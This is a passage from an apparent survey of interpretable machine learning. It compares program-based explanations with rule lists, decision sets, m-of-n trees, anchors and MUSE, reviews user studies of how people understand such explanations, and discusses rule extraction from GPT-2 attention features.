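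The test for mistakes used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by 700,000 dollars. People who saw the weights corrected this prediction less than people who did not, although the weights showed where the excess came from. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people who had one, and seeing the weights made the estimates even worse.

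A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave much the same results. In the third, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought the weights may have distracted people from the odd layout, and that guessing the model's prediction first may have anchored them on a price that was too high. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing. People who saw the weights still corrected the model less, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation. The difference disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which supports the idea that the weights distracted people.

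These experiments used a linear model, and a program might direct people's attention differently. A branch such as `if bathrooms > bedrooms` could make an unusual case easier to spot, but no participant saw one. It is safer to conclude that a good score on simulation is not evidence that people will catch errors.

### Reading a learned program

Muggleton and colleagues tested programs directly. They used logic programs, which are lists of rules that state when something is true. This one, written here in a more readable notation, defines a family relation:

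```
p(A, C)   if  p1(A, B) and p1(B, C)
p1(A, B)  if  father(A, B)
p1(A, B)  if  mother(A, B)
```

The last two lines define `p1` as true if A is the father or mother of B, so `p1` means "parent". The first line defines `p` as true if A is a parent of some B who is a parent of C. The reader has to work out that `p` therefore means "grandparent".

In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students each read four programs and answered seven questions about each. The students had all taken a course in Prolog, the language of these programs. Half of the programs had the helper rule `p1`, and the others spelled out every combination of fathers and mothers. The average scores below combine results that Muggleton and colleagues report separately for different groups of students.

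| Relation | Rules without `p1` | Rules with `p1` | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |

The relation with the longest program had the highest score. The ancestor program is half as long, but it is recursive, meaning it refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y. Everyone read the programs in the order of the table, so practice may have raised the later scores, and fatigue may have lowered the last one. Even so, a drop of two points is hard to reconcile with the idea that shorter programs are easier to understand.

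The helper rule made little difference. It raised scores only when the great-grandparent program used meaningless names such as `q1` instead of `father` and students did not have to name the relation first. Even then, the evidence was weak ($p = 0.09$).

Students who correctly named a relation scored higher on questions about it. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. But asking students to think of a name before the questions did not help them, so finding the right name may be more a sign of understanding than a cause of it.

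The second experiment tested a criterion that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A learning system is "ultra-strong" if it can teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who study only the data. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about invented chemicals. They gave 22 students some examples and asked them to find the rule, and only one succeeded. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 out of 7 questions correctly before reading the rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples, and 5.24 afterward.

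Some of that gain could come from taking a similar test twice. But a second group of 21 students, who saw the rules from the start, scored 4.33, which suggests that practice explains little of it. If the questions had the same form as in the first experiment, five of them were yes-or-no questions, and guessing would earn 2.5 points on average. To score as low as they did at first, many students must have left questions blank or answered that they didn't know. The rules may have made students more willing to answer as well as more accurate, though 4.33 and 5.24 are still well above what guessing would give.

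The paper's formal definition of comprehensibility requires people to answer questions "without further sight" of the program, but in the first experiment the program appeared again when the questions began, so the students did not have to remember it. A high score therefore shows that students with some training in Prolog can apply a program while looking at it.

### When an explanation does harm

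In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) set a harder task, in which people had to learn a strategy and then use it without help. They began with noughts and crosses, but three trials showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players win by taking three territories on one island or three with the same resource. The winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses.

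A system called MIPlain learned a logic program for winning. Its rules depend on "pairs", which are two marks of one player in a line whose third place is empty:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair. After your opponent blocks it, you must be able to win in two.

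Ai and colleagues translated these rules into sentences and pictures. They recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose first results were neither very good nor very bad. Half practised with the explanations, while the other half practised on similar positions but saw only which moves were right. Everyone then chose moves in 15 new positions without explanations.

| Positions | Effect of the explanations |
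|---|---|
| Win in one move | no clear difference |
| Win in two moves | better choices ($p = 0.028$) |
| Win in three moves | worse choices ($p = 0.005$) |

The benefit is less certain than the harm. A common correction for making three comparisons lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harmful effect is significant at that level. A second sample from a university left only nine people to compare, seven with explanations and two without, which is too few to confirm either result.

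Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. The first concerns learning. A program with $n$ rules is one of

$$m^n p^{(1+j)n}$$

possible programs, where $m$ is the number of rule templates, $p$ the number of basic relations and $j$ the largest number of conditions in a rule. With four templates, two relations and two conditions, there are 1,024 candidates for $n = 2$ and about a million for $n = 4$. If the number exceeds what people can search, they pick up only part of the strategy and play worse than before.

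The second limit is that an explanation can help only if following it takes less effort than working out the answer from the rules of the game. Ai and colleagues measure this effort by counting the symbols a person has to handle while running the program. Making one legal move on a nine-cell board has a count of 34. For a win in one move, the explanation saves no effort, because the player still has to look for a line to complete. For a win in two moves, the player can count pairs instead of searching through the opponent's replies.

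The window fits the results, but the experiment tests it only weakly. Ai and colleagues estimated the first limit from participants' written descriptions of their strategies. The online participants rarely described more than two rules' worth of the three-move strategy, and the students rarely more than four. The full strategy has seven rules, so it exceeds the limit. Both the limit and the harm come from the same people on the same task, so testing whether the formula predicts harm in advance would require a new task.

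### What research on source code adds

Software engineers have run many more experiments on how people read programs, to find out whether a tool can flag code that colleagues will struggle with. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) describes an experiment in which Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 measures with how well professional developers understood pieces of Java code. The measures included lines of code, the quality of comments and the developers' experience. Only one measure correlated with reading time, at 0.11, and eight correlated with the developers' ratings, none more strongly than 0.13. Trockman and colleagues later reanalysed the same data, focusing on combinations of measures, and found that features of the code had a small but significant effect.

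Muñoz Barón and colleagues evaluated a newer metric, Cognitive Complexity, which SonarSource designed to measure how hard code is to understand. It adds a point for each break in the linear flow, such as a loop or a condition, and extra points for nesting. A loop with an `if` inside it scores 3, one for the loop and two for the nested `if`. A `switch` statement scores 1 however many cases it has, because a reader can understand the list of cases quickly.

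They combined data from ten earlier studies, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 individual evaluations.

| Measure of understanding | Studies | Average correlation | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how easy the code is | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |

People took longer to understand more complex code and rated it worse, but they answered questions about it almost as well as they did for simpler code. The complexity measure had a correlation of 0.54 with time, so it accounts for about 29% of the variation in time. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged over all readers of each piece of code before comparing, so the measure is less useful for predicting how long any one person will take.

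With the alien rule sets, too, complexity affected how long people took but not how accurate they were. Muñoz Barón and colleagues think readers compensate for difficult code by spending longer on it, as Börstler and a co-author had observed with longer pieces of code. An experiment without a time limit can therefore make a bad explanation look as good as a better one.

Code length alone is a weak predictor in this research. Lines of code were among the 121 measures that Scalabrino and colleagues tried. In a brain-imaging experiment with 16 students and 12 pieces of code, lines of code had the weakest relation to concentration of the measures tested, although the sample was too small to be conclusive. *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (Peitek, Apel and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate brain-imaging study, with 19 participants, that examined whether such measures reflect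 how hard code is to understand. *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics*, which also draws on neuroscience, reports that popular measures, including SonarSource's, deviate considerably from programmers' own sense of complexity.

How well a measure predicts understanding also depends on the task. Kasto and a co-author compared several measures of code with students' answers in a first-year Java exam. Some measures, including nesting depth, correlated with how well students worked out a program's output, but none correlated significantly with how well they explained in plain English what a program did. Nesting may make a program harder to run by hand without making its purpose harder to see, or the explanation questions may have tested other skills.

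Research on how people understand professional code applies only loosely to program explanations. A program that imitates a neural network may lack the comments, the familiar names and the purpose that a programmer gives to professional code.

### Plausibility and confidence

Asking people which explanation they prefer is cheaper than testing them, but the answers measure something else. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, define plausibility as how likely a user is to accept a model as an explanation for a prediction. In their experiments, people had no strong preference for short rules, and in some domains they slightly preferred longer ones. Consider two rules:

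```
if Smoker: high risk
if Smoker and Age >= 50 and Diabetic: high risk
```

Adding conditions to a rule can only reduce the number of cases it covers, and the extra conditions may have nothing to do with the model's output. People may still find the longer rule more convincing because it gives more reasons. Fürnkranz and colleagues connect their results to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

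People may understand an explanation they find implausible, or accept a plausible one that leaves them misunderstanding the model. A rule that exposes a real fault in a model, such as treating patients with asthma as healthier, may be easy to apply but hard to believe. The law students who trusted a bail model after seeing a surrogate that left out race found the explanation plausible, but it misled them about the model. Readers may also like a longer rule even though it takes them more time to use, so their preference is not a reason to add conditions.

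Stated confidence is also a poor guide to behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model said they were more confident in its predictions than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. The difference was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not follow the model more closely. The difference in confidence did not appear in the second experiment, which was nearly identical apart from the prices.

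Difficulty ratings were a better measure with the alien rule sets, where they mostly rose and fell with response time. Lage and colleagues point out that this may reflect pay rather than understanding, because the online workers earned more per hour when they answered faster.

### A minimal test

None of these experiments gave people ordinary code written to explain a separate model. Muggleton and colleagues came closest, but their programs were themselves what the system had learned, so there was no second model for the programs to misdescribe. A basic test of a program explanation for the hospital's model would need four things:

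1. **A task with right answers.** Participants predict the model's output for new patients and say whether a given change would alter it. The experimenter marks the answers against the model, not the program. If the program's fidelity is 90% on these patients, someone who runs it perfectly gets 90% of the predictions right. Half of the patients should be high-risk according to the model, so that always giving the same answer scores 50%.
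2. **A comparison group.** Chance assigns some participants to study patients with the model's outputs but no program. Without this group, a score of 80% could come from common sense about patients. A further group could get a rule list of equal fidelity, to test whether the program is better than an older form.
3. **A time limit.** Every group gets the same total time for studying and answering, ideally about as much as a doctor would have. The experimenter also has to decide whether the program stays in view, because applying a program and remembering it are different skills.
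4. **Cases where the model errs.** Suppose the model is wrong about 5 of 20 patients. Participants see its output and accept or overrule it. The experimenter counts how many of the 5 errors they catch and how many of the 15 correct outputs they wrongly overrule, since someone who overrules everything catches every error. Participants should not predict the model's output for these patients first, in case their own guess anchors them.

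The groups also have to be large enough. If each person answers one yes-or-no question and about half of the answers are right, chance alone can produce a difference of about 26 percentage points between two groups of 29, the group size in the Island Game. With 250 people per group, as in the first apartment experiment, chance can produce a difference of about 9 points. Asking each person several questions reduces this difference, but not as much as collecting the same number of answers from different people. The participants should also resemble the intended readers, because students who have taken a course in Prolog may understand a program that a doctor cannot.

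## How programs compare with rules

A rule list is a program that uses only `if`, `else`, `and`, `not` and tests such as `Age >= 50`. Python has all of these, so comparing programs with rules means comparing a larger language with a smaller one it contains. The shortest program in the larger language can't be longer than the shortest rule list, because that rule list is also a program in the larger language. But the larger language is harder to search, and its programs can take more work to read.

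How much length a program saves depends on which extra operations the language permits and whether they help describe the model's behaviour. On the diabetes records, mimic programs restricted to threshold tests were as large as decision trees.

### Two functions of five inputs

Suppose a model has five yes-or-no inputs, `a` to `e`, and outputs "yes" if at least three of them are true. A second model outputs "yes" if an odd number are true. In Python, where true counts as 1, each model takes one line:

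```
At least three:  a + b + c + d + e >= 3
Odd number:      (a + b + c + d + e) % 2 == 1
```

The older forms need much more space:

| Form | At least three | Odd number |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set | 10 rules of 3 conditions | 16 rules of 5 conditions |
| Decision tree | 19 tests | 31 tests |
| Decision diagram | 9 tests | 9 tests |
| Program | 1 line | 1 line |

The first rule set needs 10 rules, one for each choice of three inputs, such as `if a and b and c: yes`. In the second, every rule must check every input, because flipping any input changes the answer, so each of the 16 "yes" cases needs its own rule.

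A decision diagram is smaller than a tree because its branches can rejoin. For the odd-number model, a reader partway through only needs to know whether the count so far is odd or even, so the diagram needs only one test of `a` and two tests of each later input. Each test stands for one value of a running count, so the diagram is a counting loop written out in full.

Line counts favour programs, but programs are also smaller when measured by the number of nodes in the expression tree. The first program has 11 nodes, compared with 59 for its rule set, and the second has 13, compared with 199. The gap widens with more inputs. With 20 inputs, describing the odd-number model takes 524,288 rules or a diagram of 39 tests, while the program is still one line.

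A rule list does better than a rule set on the first model, because later rules can rely on earlier ones:

```
if c and d and e:                      yes
else if not c and not d and not e:     no
else if a and b:                       yes
else if not a and not b:               no
else if c and d:                       yes
else if c and e:                       yes
else if d and e:                       yes
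else:                                  no
```

Seven rules and a default replace the ten rules. But the third rule, "if `a` and `b`, then yes", is true only at its position in the list, because two true inputs alone are not enough for a yes.

### Exceptions without a pattern

Suppose a model outputs "yes" for only four combinations of true inputs: `b` alone; `a`, `c` and `d`; `d` and `e`; and `a`, `b` and `e`. Any two of these combinations differ in at least two inputs, so no rule can cover both without also covering a "no" case. The rule set therefore needs four rules with five conditions each. A program can check whether the input is in a list of the four combinations, but it still has to contain the list. Another program could look up the answer in a 32-digit binary number with a single line of code, but that line is short only because the number contains the answers to all 32 cases.

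Most functions have no short program. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 cases and $2^{1024}$ possible functions, but there are fewer than $2^{1023}$ programs shorter than 1,023 bits. More than half of the functions therefore need a program of at least 1,023 bits, or about 205 nodes at 5 bits per node. A short program exists only if the model's behaviour has a regularity that the language can express.

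### Giving rules a richer condition

Someone who prefers rules can reply that the first example only shows that the conditions were too simple. TREPAN, the tree-growing algorithm by Craven and Shavlik, uses m-of-n conditions, which hold if at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions hold. For instance, `2-of-{a, not b, c}` replaces

```
(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c)
```

The first model then needs just one test, `3-of-{a, b, c, d, e}`. TREPAN looks for such a test by starting with the best single condition and adding others one at a time, keeping $m$ the same or raising it by one. At each step it picks the test with the highest gain ratio, which measures how well a test separates the answers, adjusted for how evenly it divides the inputs. If all 32 inputs are equally likely, this search can go from `a` to `2-of-{a, b}`, then to two of three, two of four and three of five. The gain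 ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.18, 0.30, 0.47 and 1.

M-of-n conditions also shorten the check for whether an odd number of five inputs are true. A list can test whether at least five inputs are true (yes), then at least four (no), three (yes), two (no) and one (yes). These five tests replace 16 rules. TREPAN could not produce this list because it does not allow a feature to appear in two such tests on one path. Without that restriction, generating an input that satisfies all the tests on a path could become a hard search problem. The greedy search would also have no basis for choosing tests, since a test on fewer than all five inputs gives no information about whether the count is odd.

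In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, the richer tests made trees shallower but not always simpler. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data, and counted an m-of-n test as $n$ symbols.

| Task | Tests, C4.5 | Tests, TREPAN | Symbols, C4.5 | Symbols, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 | 11.8 | 17.5 | 20.8 |
| DNA promoters | 11.2 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 23.8 |
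| Protein-coding DNA | 155.0 | 10.0 | 155.0 | 36.0 |
| Congressional votes | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.1 | 20.8 |

TREPAN's trees had fewer tests than C4.5's on all four tasks but more symbols on three of them. Part of the difference in tests arose because Craven and Shavlik limited TREPAN's trees to 15 tests and did not set such a limit for C4.5's. Despite having fewer tests, TREPAN's trees were more accurate on all four tasks.

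M-of-n conditions don't help when a model compares two numerical features. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a boundary at $y = x$, which a decision tree "shatters" into many rules that are as uninformative to a person as a neural network's weights. A program can express the comparison as `y > x`. If $x$ and $y$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a tree can cut the square into 25 vertical strips and choose one threshold for $y$ in each. That tree has 49 tests and is still wrong on 1% of the points.

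When a rule language lacks an operation, its designers can add it. One that gains counting, formulas, and comparisons between features becomes a programming language, so the useful question is which operations the reader should have to understand.

### Reading one rule at a time

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested whether people understand their rule sets, called decision sets, better than rule lists. They showed each of 47 students in a data mining course either a decision set or a rule list that predicted diseases from medical records. The students described the patients who would get a particular diagnosis and answered true-or-false questions about whether certain facts were enough to be sure of a diagnosis.

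| | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time for a correct description | 113 s | 397 s |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false question | 28 s | 36 s |

A common mistake with the list was to ignore the earlier rules. This could explain the large difference in descriptions, but the two groups also read different models. Separate algorithms had learned the set and the list, and the list had no rule for two of the six diseases. Describing everyone with a certain diagnosis is also the task best suited to a rule set. Tracing one patient through a list is easier, because the reader can stop at the first rule that applies.

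Overlapping rules can still mislead someone who reads them one at a time, because the tie-break may override the rule they are reading. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore penalise overlap when they learn a set of rules.

The rule that fires is also not always a sufficient reason for the answer. In the seven-rule list above, the third rule mentions only `a` and `b`, and it gives the answer "yes" for an input with `a`, `b` and `c` true. However, all three facts are needed to guarantee that answer. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites an argument that people still need software to compute sufficient reasons for rule-based models, because finding them by hand can mean solving an NP-hard problem. Programs have the same difficulty, and it gets worse as more lines depend on earlier ones.

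### Letting the reader choose the region

A doctor may want to know how a model treats one group of patients, such as smokers. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, present a method called MUSE that arranges its rules around this question. Outer rules divide the inputs into regions, and inner rules describe the model's output within each region. The user can specify which features define the regions. The earlier hospital model, which uses smoking from the age of 50 and diabetes below it, would look like this to someone interested in smoking:

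```
if Smoker:
    if Age >= 50: high risk
    if Age < 50 and Diabetic: high risk
    if Age < 50 and not Diabetic: low risk
if not Smoker:
    if Age >= 50: low risk
    if Age < 50 and Diabetic: high risk
    if Age < 50 and not Diabetic: low risk
```

The same model needs only four inner rules when it is organised by age. The version for smokers is longer than necessary, so it would score worse on description length, but it puts the answer to the doctor's question in one place.

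In the main user study, 33 people each saw one kind of explanation of a neural network that diagnoses depression and answered five questions about it. Another 11 people answered the same questions using a MUSE explanation whose outer rules matched each question.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 83.7% | 369 s |
| Decision set | 89.2% | 231 s |
| MUSE, regions chosen by the method | 94.5% | 160 s |
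| MUSE, regions matched to the question | 98.3% | 78 s |

If the 33 people were divided equally, the difference in accuracy between MUSE and the decision set is about three answers out of 55. The differences in time are larger. Matching the regions to the question halved the time again, although real users would first have to know which features to ask for. Lakkaraju and colleagues marked the answers against the explanation, so the scores measure how well people read the rules, not how well they could predict the neural network.

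### Stating where an explanation applies

A program that imitates a model usually returns an answer for every input, even where it imitates the model badly. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) propose rules that cover only some inputs. An anchor is a condition that the input being explained meets, and the model gives the same output for nearly all other inputs that meet it. For a sentiment model, the presence of the words "not" and "bad" might be an anchor for "positive". If a sentence lacks one of these words, the anchor gives no prediction.

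An anchor $A$ for an input $x$ has two scores:

$$\text{precision}(A) = \Pr[\,f(z) = f(x) \mid A(z)\,], \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = \Pr[\,A(z)\,]$$

Here $f$ is the model and $z$ is a random variation on the input. Precision is how often the model gives the same output when the anchor holds, and coverage is how often the anchor holds. The method adds conditions one at a time, keeps the ten best candidates and samples more variations until there is enough evidence that a candidate's precision is at least 95%. Among the anchors it finds, it returns the one with the most coverage.

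For the "at least three" model, suppose that all 32 cases are equally likely and that `a`, `b` and `c` are true in the case being explained. The condition `a and b` has a coverage of 25% but a precision of only 87.5%, so it is not an anchor at the 95% level. Adding `c` raises the precision to 100% and halves the coverage to 12.5%. For the "odd number" model, any condition that leaves out an input has a precision of 50%, so every anchor has to list all five inputs and covers one case in 32.

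Ribeiro and colleagues report the same weakness near a real model's decision boundary. In their example, a model assigned a person a 57% probability of earning over 50,000 dollars. The anchor listed nine of the person's twelve features, which shows that the prediction is fragile but not much else.

A study of 26 students compared anchors with LIME's weighted sums. The students predicted the outputs of an income model, a rearrest model, and a model that answers questions about images, and they could answer "I don't know". The table gives estimated shares of all questions that they answered correctly and incorrectly after seeing one explanation, based on average precision and the average share of questions answered.

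| Task | LIME: right | LIME: wrong | Anchor: right | Anchor: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61% | 28% | 43% | 0% |
| Rearrest | 54% | 1% | 24% | 1% |
| First image | 41% | 30% | 30% | 2% |
| Second image | 41% | 13% | 27% | 0% |

People with anchors made very few wrong predictions, but they also made fewer right ones because they more often declined to answer. Whether that is better depends on how serious a mistake would be. The advantage of anchors also disappeared on the income task after a second explanation, when people's precision was 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME.

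An anchor gives conditions that are sufficient for a prediction but not necessary. One anchor for the rearrest model covers unmarried black men with one to five earlier offences whose crime was not against property. The reader can't tell from this anchor whether the prediction would change for a white man with the same record. A program that includes race would let the reader work that out, to the extent that the program is faithful to the model.

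A program could also return "unknown" outside the region where it is reliable. The language allows this, but a search that maximises fidelity over all inputs counts "unknown" as an error.

### What the extra operations cost a reader

Programs can use operations that rules usually lack. Each operation shortens the explanation but adds work for anyone tracing a case by hand.

| Operation | Example | What it replaces | Work in tracing one case |
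|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | `y > 2 * x + 1` | a staircase of thresholds | calculating each side |
| Counting | at least three of five | 10 rules | keeping a tally |
| Loop | the same step for every word | separate rules for each length | one pass per word |
| Memory | the carry in binary addition | 255 rules for two 8-bit numbers | all the earlier steps |
| Reusable part | `parent`, used twice in `grandparent` | repeated conditions | finding the definition and returning |

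A rule set needs 255 rules to determine the final carry directly from the 16 input bits. The program instead updates one variable eight times. To find the carry at step eight, a reader of the program has to go through the first seven steps, whereas a rule refers only to the inputs.

Loops also let a single explanation cover inputs of different lengths. A rule set over named inputs applies to a fixed number of them, so a rule set for lists of five numbers doesn't apply to a list of six. A program with a loop can handle both, and a tester can check whether its output on long lists matches the model's.

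The best evidence that arithmetic makes explanations harder to use comes from the anchors study. On the income task, people took 13 seconds per prediction with one anchor and 28.5 seconds with one weighted sum, and many commented that anchors were easier to apply than combining weights. Some of the difference may come from people quickly answering "I don't know" when an anchor did not apply. The alien rule sets suggest that looking up the definitions of reusable parts adds 8 to 13 seconds. The low scores on the recursive ancestor program suggest that repetition is hard to follow, but that program had no loop and no changing variable, so the effect of loops and changing variables remains largely unmeasured.

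### Rules for attention features

Rules can also describe a language model's internal features. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. They used sparse autoencoders to express each head's output as a combination of features from a dictionary of 2,048. Researchers usually interpret such a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Friedman and colleagues instead looked for rules that predict when it is active.

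They describe three kinds:

- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one item appears somewhere before another. With a Canadian city earlier in the text, the word "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule suppresses it. If the city is Montreal, "speaks" no longer promotes "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs, or on which of two things occurs more often.

Each skip-gram rule has two scores, computed from the head's weights. The attention score measures how strongly the later item attends to the earlier one, and the value score measures how much the earlier item promotes the output feature. One feature in the first layer is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", but the token "twitter" suppresses it. The value score for "twitter" is close to zero (−0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://"), but "com" attends to "twitter" more strongly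 than to "://" (0.097 against 0.079). The attention weights must add up to 1, so "twitter" suppresses the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://".

The 24,576 possible input features form about 600 million pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 earlier items with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 later items with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by their effect on a small set of texts. The description of each output feature is a list of pairs joined by `or`.

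About 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, according to the paper. For some features, a single rule describes most of the behavior, such as "If" followed later by "then". But if every feature needed 100 rules, a full description of the 144 heads would have about 29 million rules.

The rules fit worse in later layers, even when there are more of them. They also rest on the assumption that attention depends on one feature at each position, although it can depend on several at once. For example, a head might connect "If" with "then" only when the two are close together. Another assumption is that the same feature both attracts attention and promotes the output, which may not be true.

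Absence rules are a more basic gap, because a list of skip-grams contains no exceptions. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of first-layer features with absence rules, with over a fourth in the abstract, over a third in the introduction, and a majority in the results section. An intervention test supports the idea of such rules. When Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of a suppressing word to the start of a text, the feature became less active with each copy. The paper gives only a few examples of counting rules.

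The test of the skip-gram rules was lenient. The rules had to distinguish the texts that activate a feature most from random texts that do not activate it at all. Random texts rarely contain something that could wrongly trigger a rule, such as a web address with "twitter" in it, so rules that fire too often score only slightly worse. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this. Since half of the texts were positive, a rule that always predicts "active" would have an $F_1$ score of 0.67.

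The code that Hayes and colleagues generated for attention heads describes where a head attends, whereas the rules predict when one feature of the head's output is active. Because they explain different things, the length of one short program per head is not directly comparable to that of 100 rules per feature. The programs also refer to words and grammar, while the rules refer to learned features. Those features correspond to tokens in the first layer, but in later layers someone still has to find out what they mean.

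Friedman and colleagues began with pairs of items and found that they also needed exceptions and counts. A rule list can express an exception by placing it first. Comparing two counts takes one line in a program, while a rule set has to list the combinations.

### What both forms usually leave out

Some facts about a model are missing from most rules and programs, however faithful they are:

- The model's confidence. A patient with a probability of 0.51 and one with 0.99 both appear as "high risk". A program could return the probability, but a search that scores only yes-or-no agreement has no reason to produce one.
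- Rare cases. If a model treats one patient in 1,000 differently, 74 random tests will miss this about 93% of the time. Some methods exclude such cases from the start. Both decision sets and MUSE consider only conditions that hold for at least 1% of the data, which in the bail records means at least 862 of 86,152 defendants.
- Which of two correlated features the model uses. As with income and postcode, the search may pick either one if both fit the data.
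- Why training produced the behaviour. An anchor or a program can show that a model's output depends on race, but not whether the cause is biased labels, a skewed sample or an indirect effect of another feature. Answering that takes the training data or new training runs.

### Which form for which reader

These recommendations are judgements based on the examples and studies above, not results of a direct comparison of all the forms.

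| What needs explaining | Reader | Suitable form | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | applicant or patient | anchor | no answer for most other cases |
| Which cases get a certain output | doctor or judge | rule set with little overlap | overlaps need a tie-breaking rule |
| Behaviour in a chosen group | doctor or auditor | two-level rules, as in MUSE | repeats conditions |
| A count of warning signs | doctor | m-of-n condition | hides which signs matter more |
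| A comparison or formula | analyst | short program with arithmetic | calculation for every case |
| Behaviour on sequences of any length | programmer | program with a loop and memory | many steps to trace |
| Unrelated exceptions | auditor | table or list of the cases | no shorter form to find |
| Where an attention head attends | researcher | short program | omits what the head passes on |
| When an attention feature is active | researcher | skip-gram and absence rules | about 100 rules per feature |
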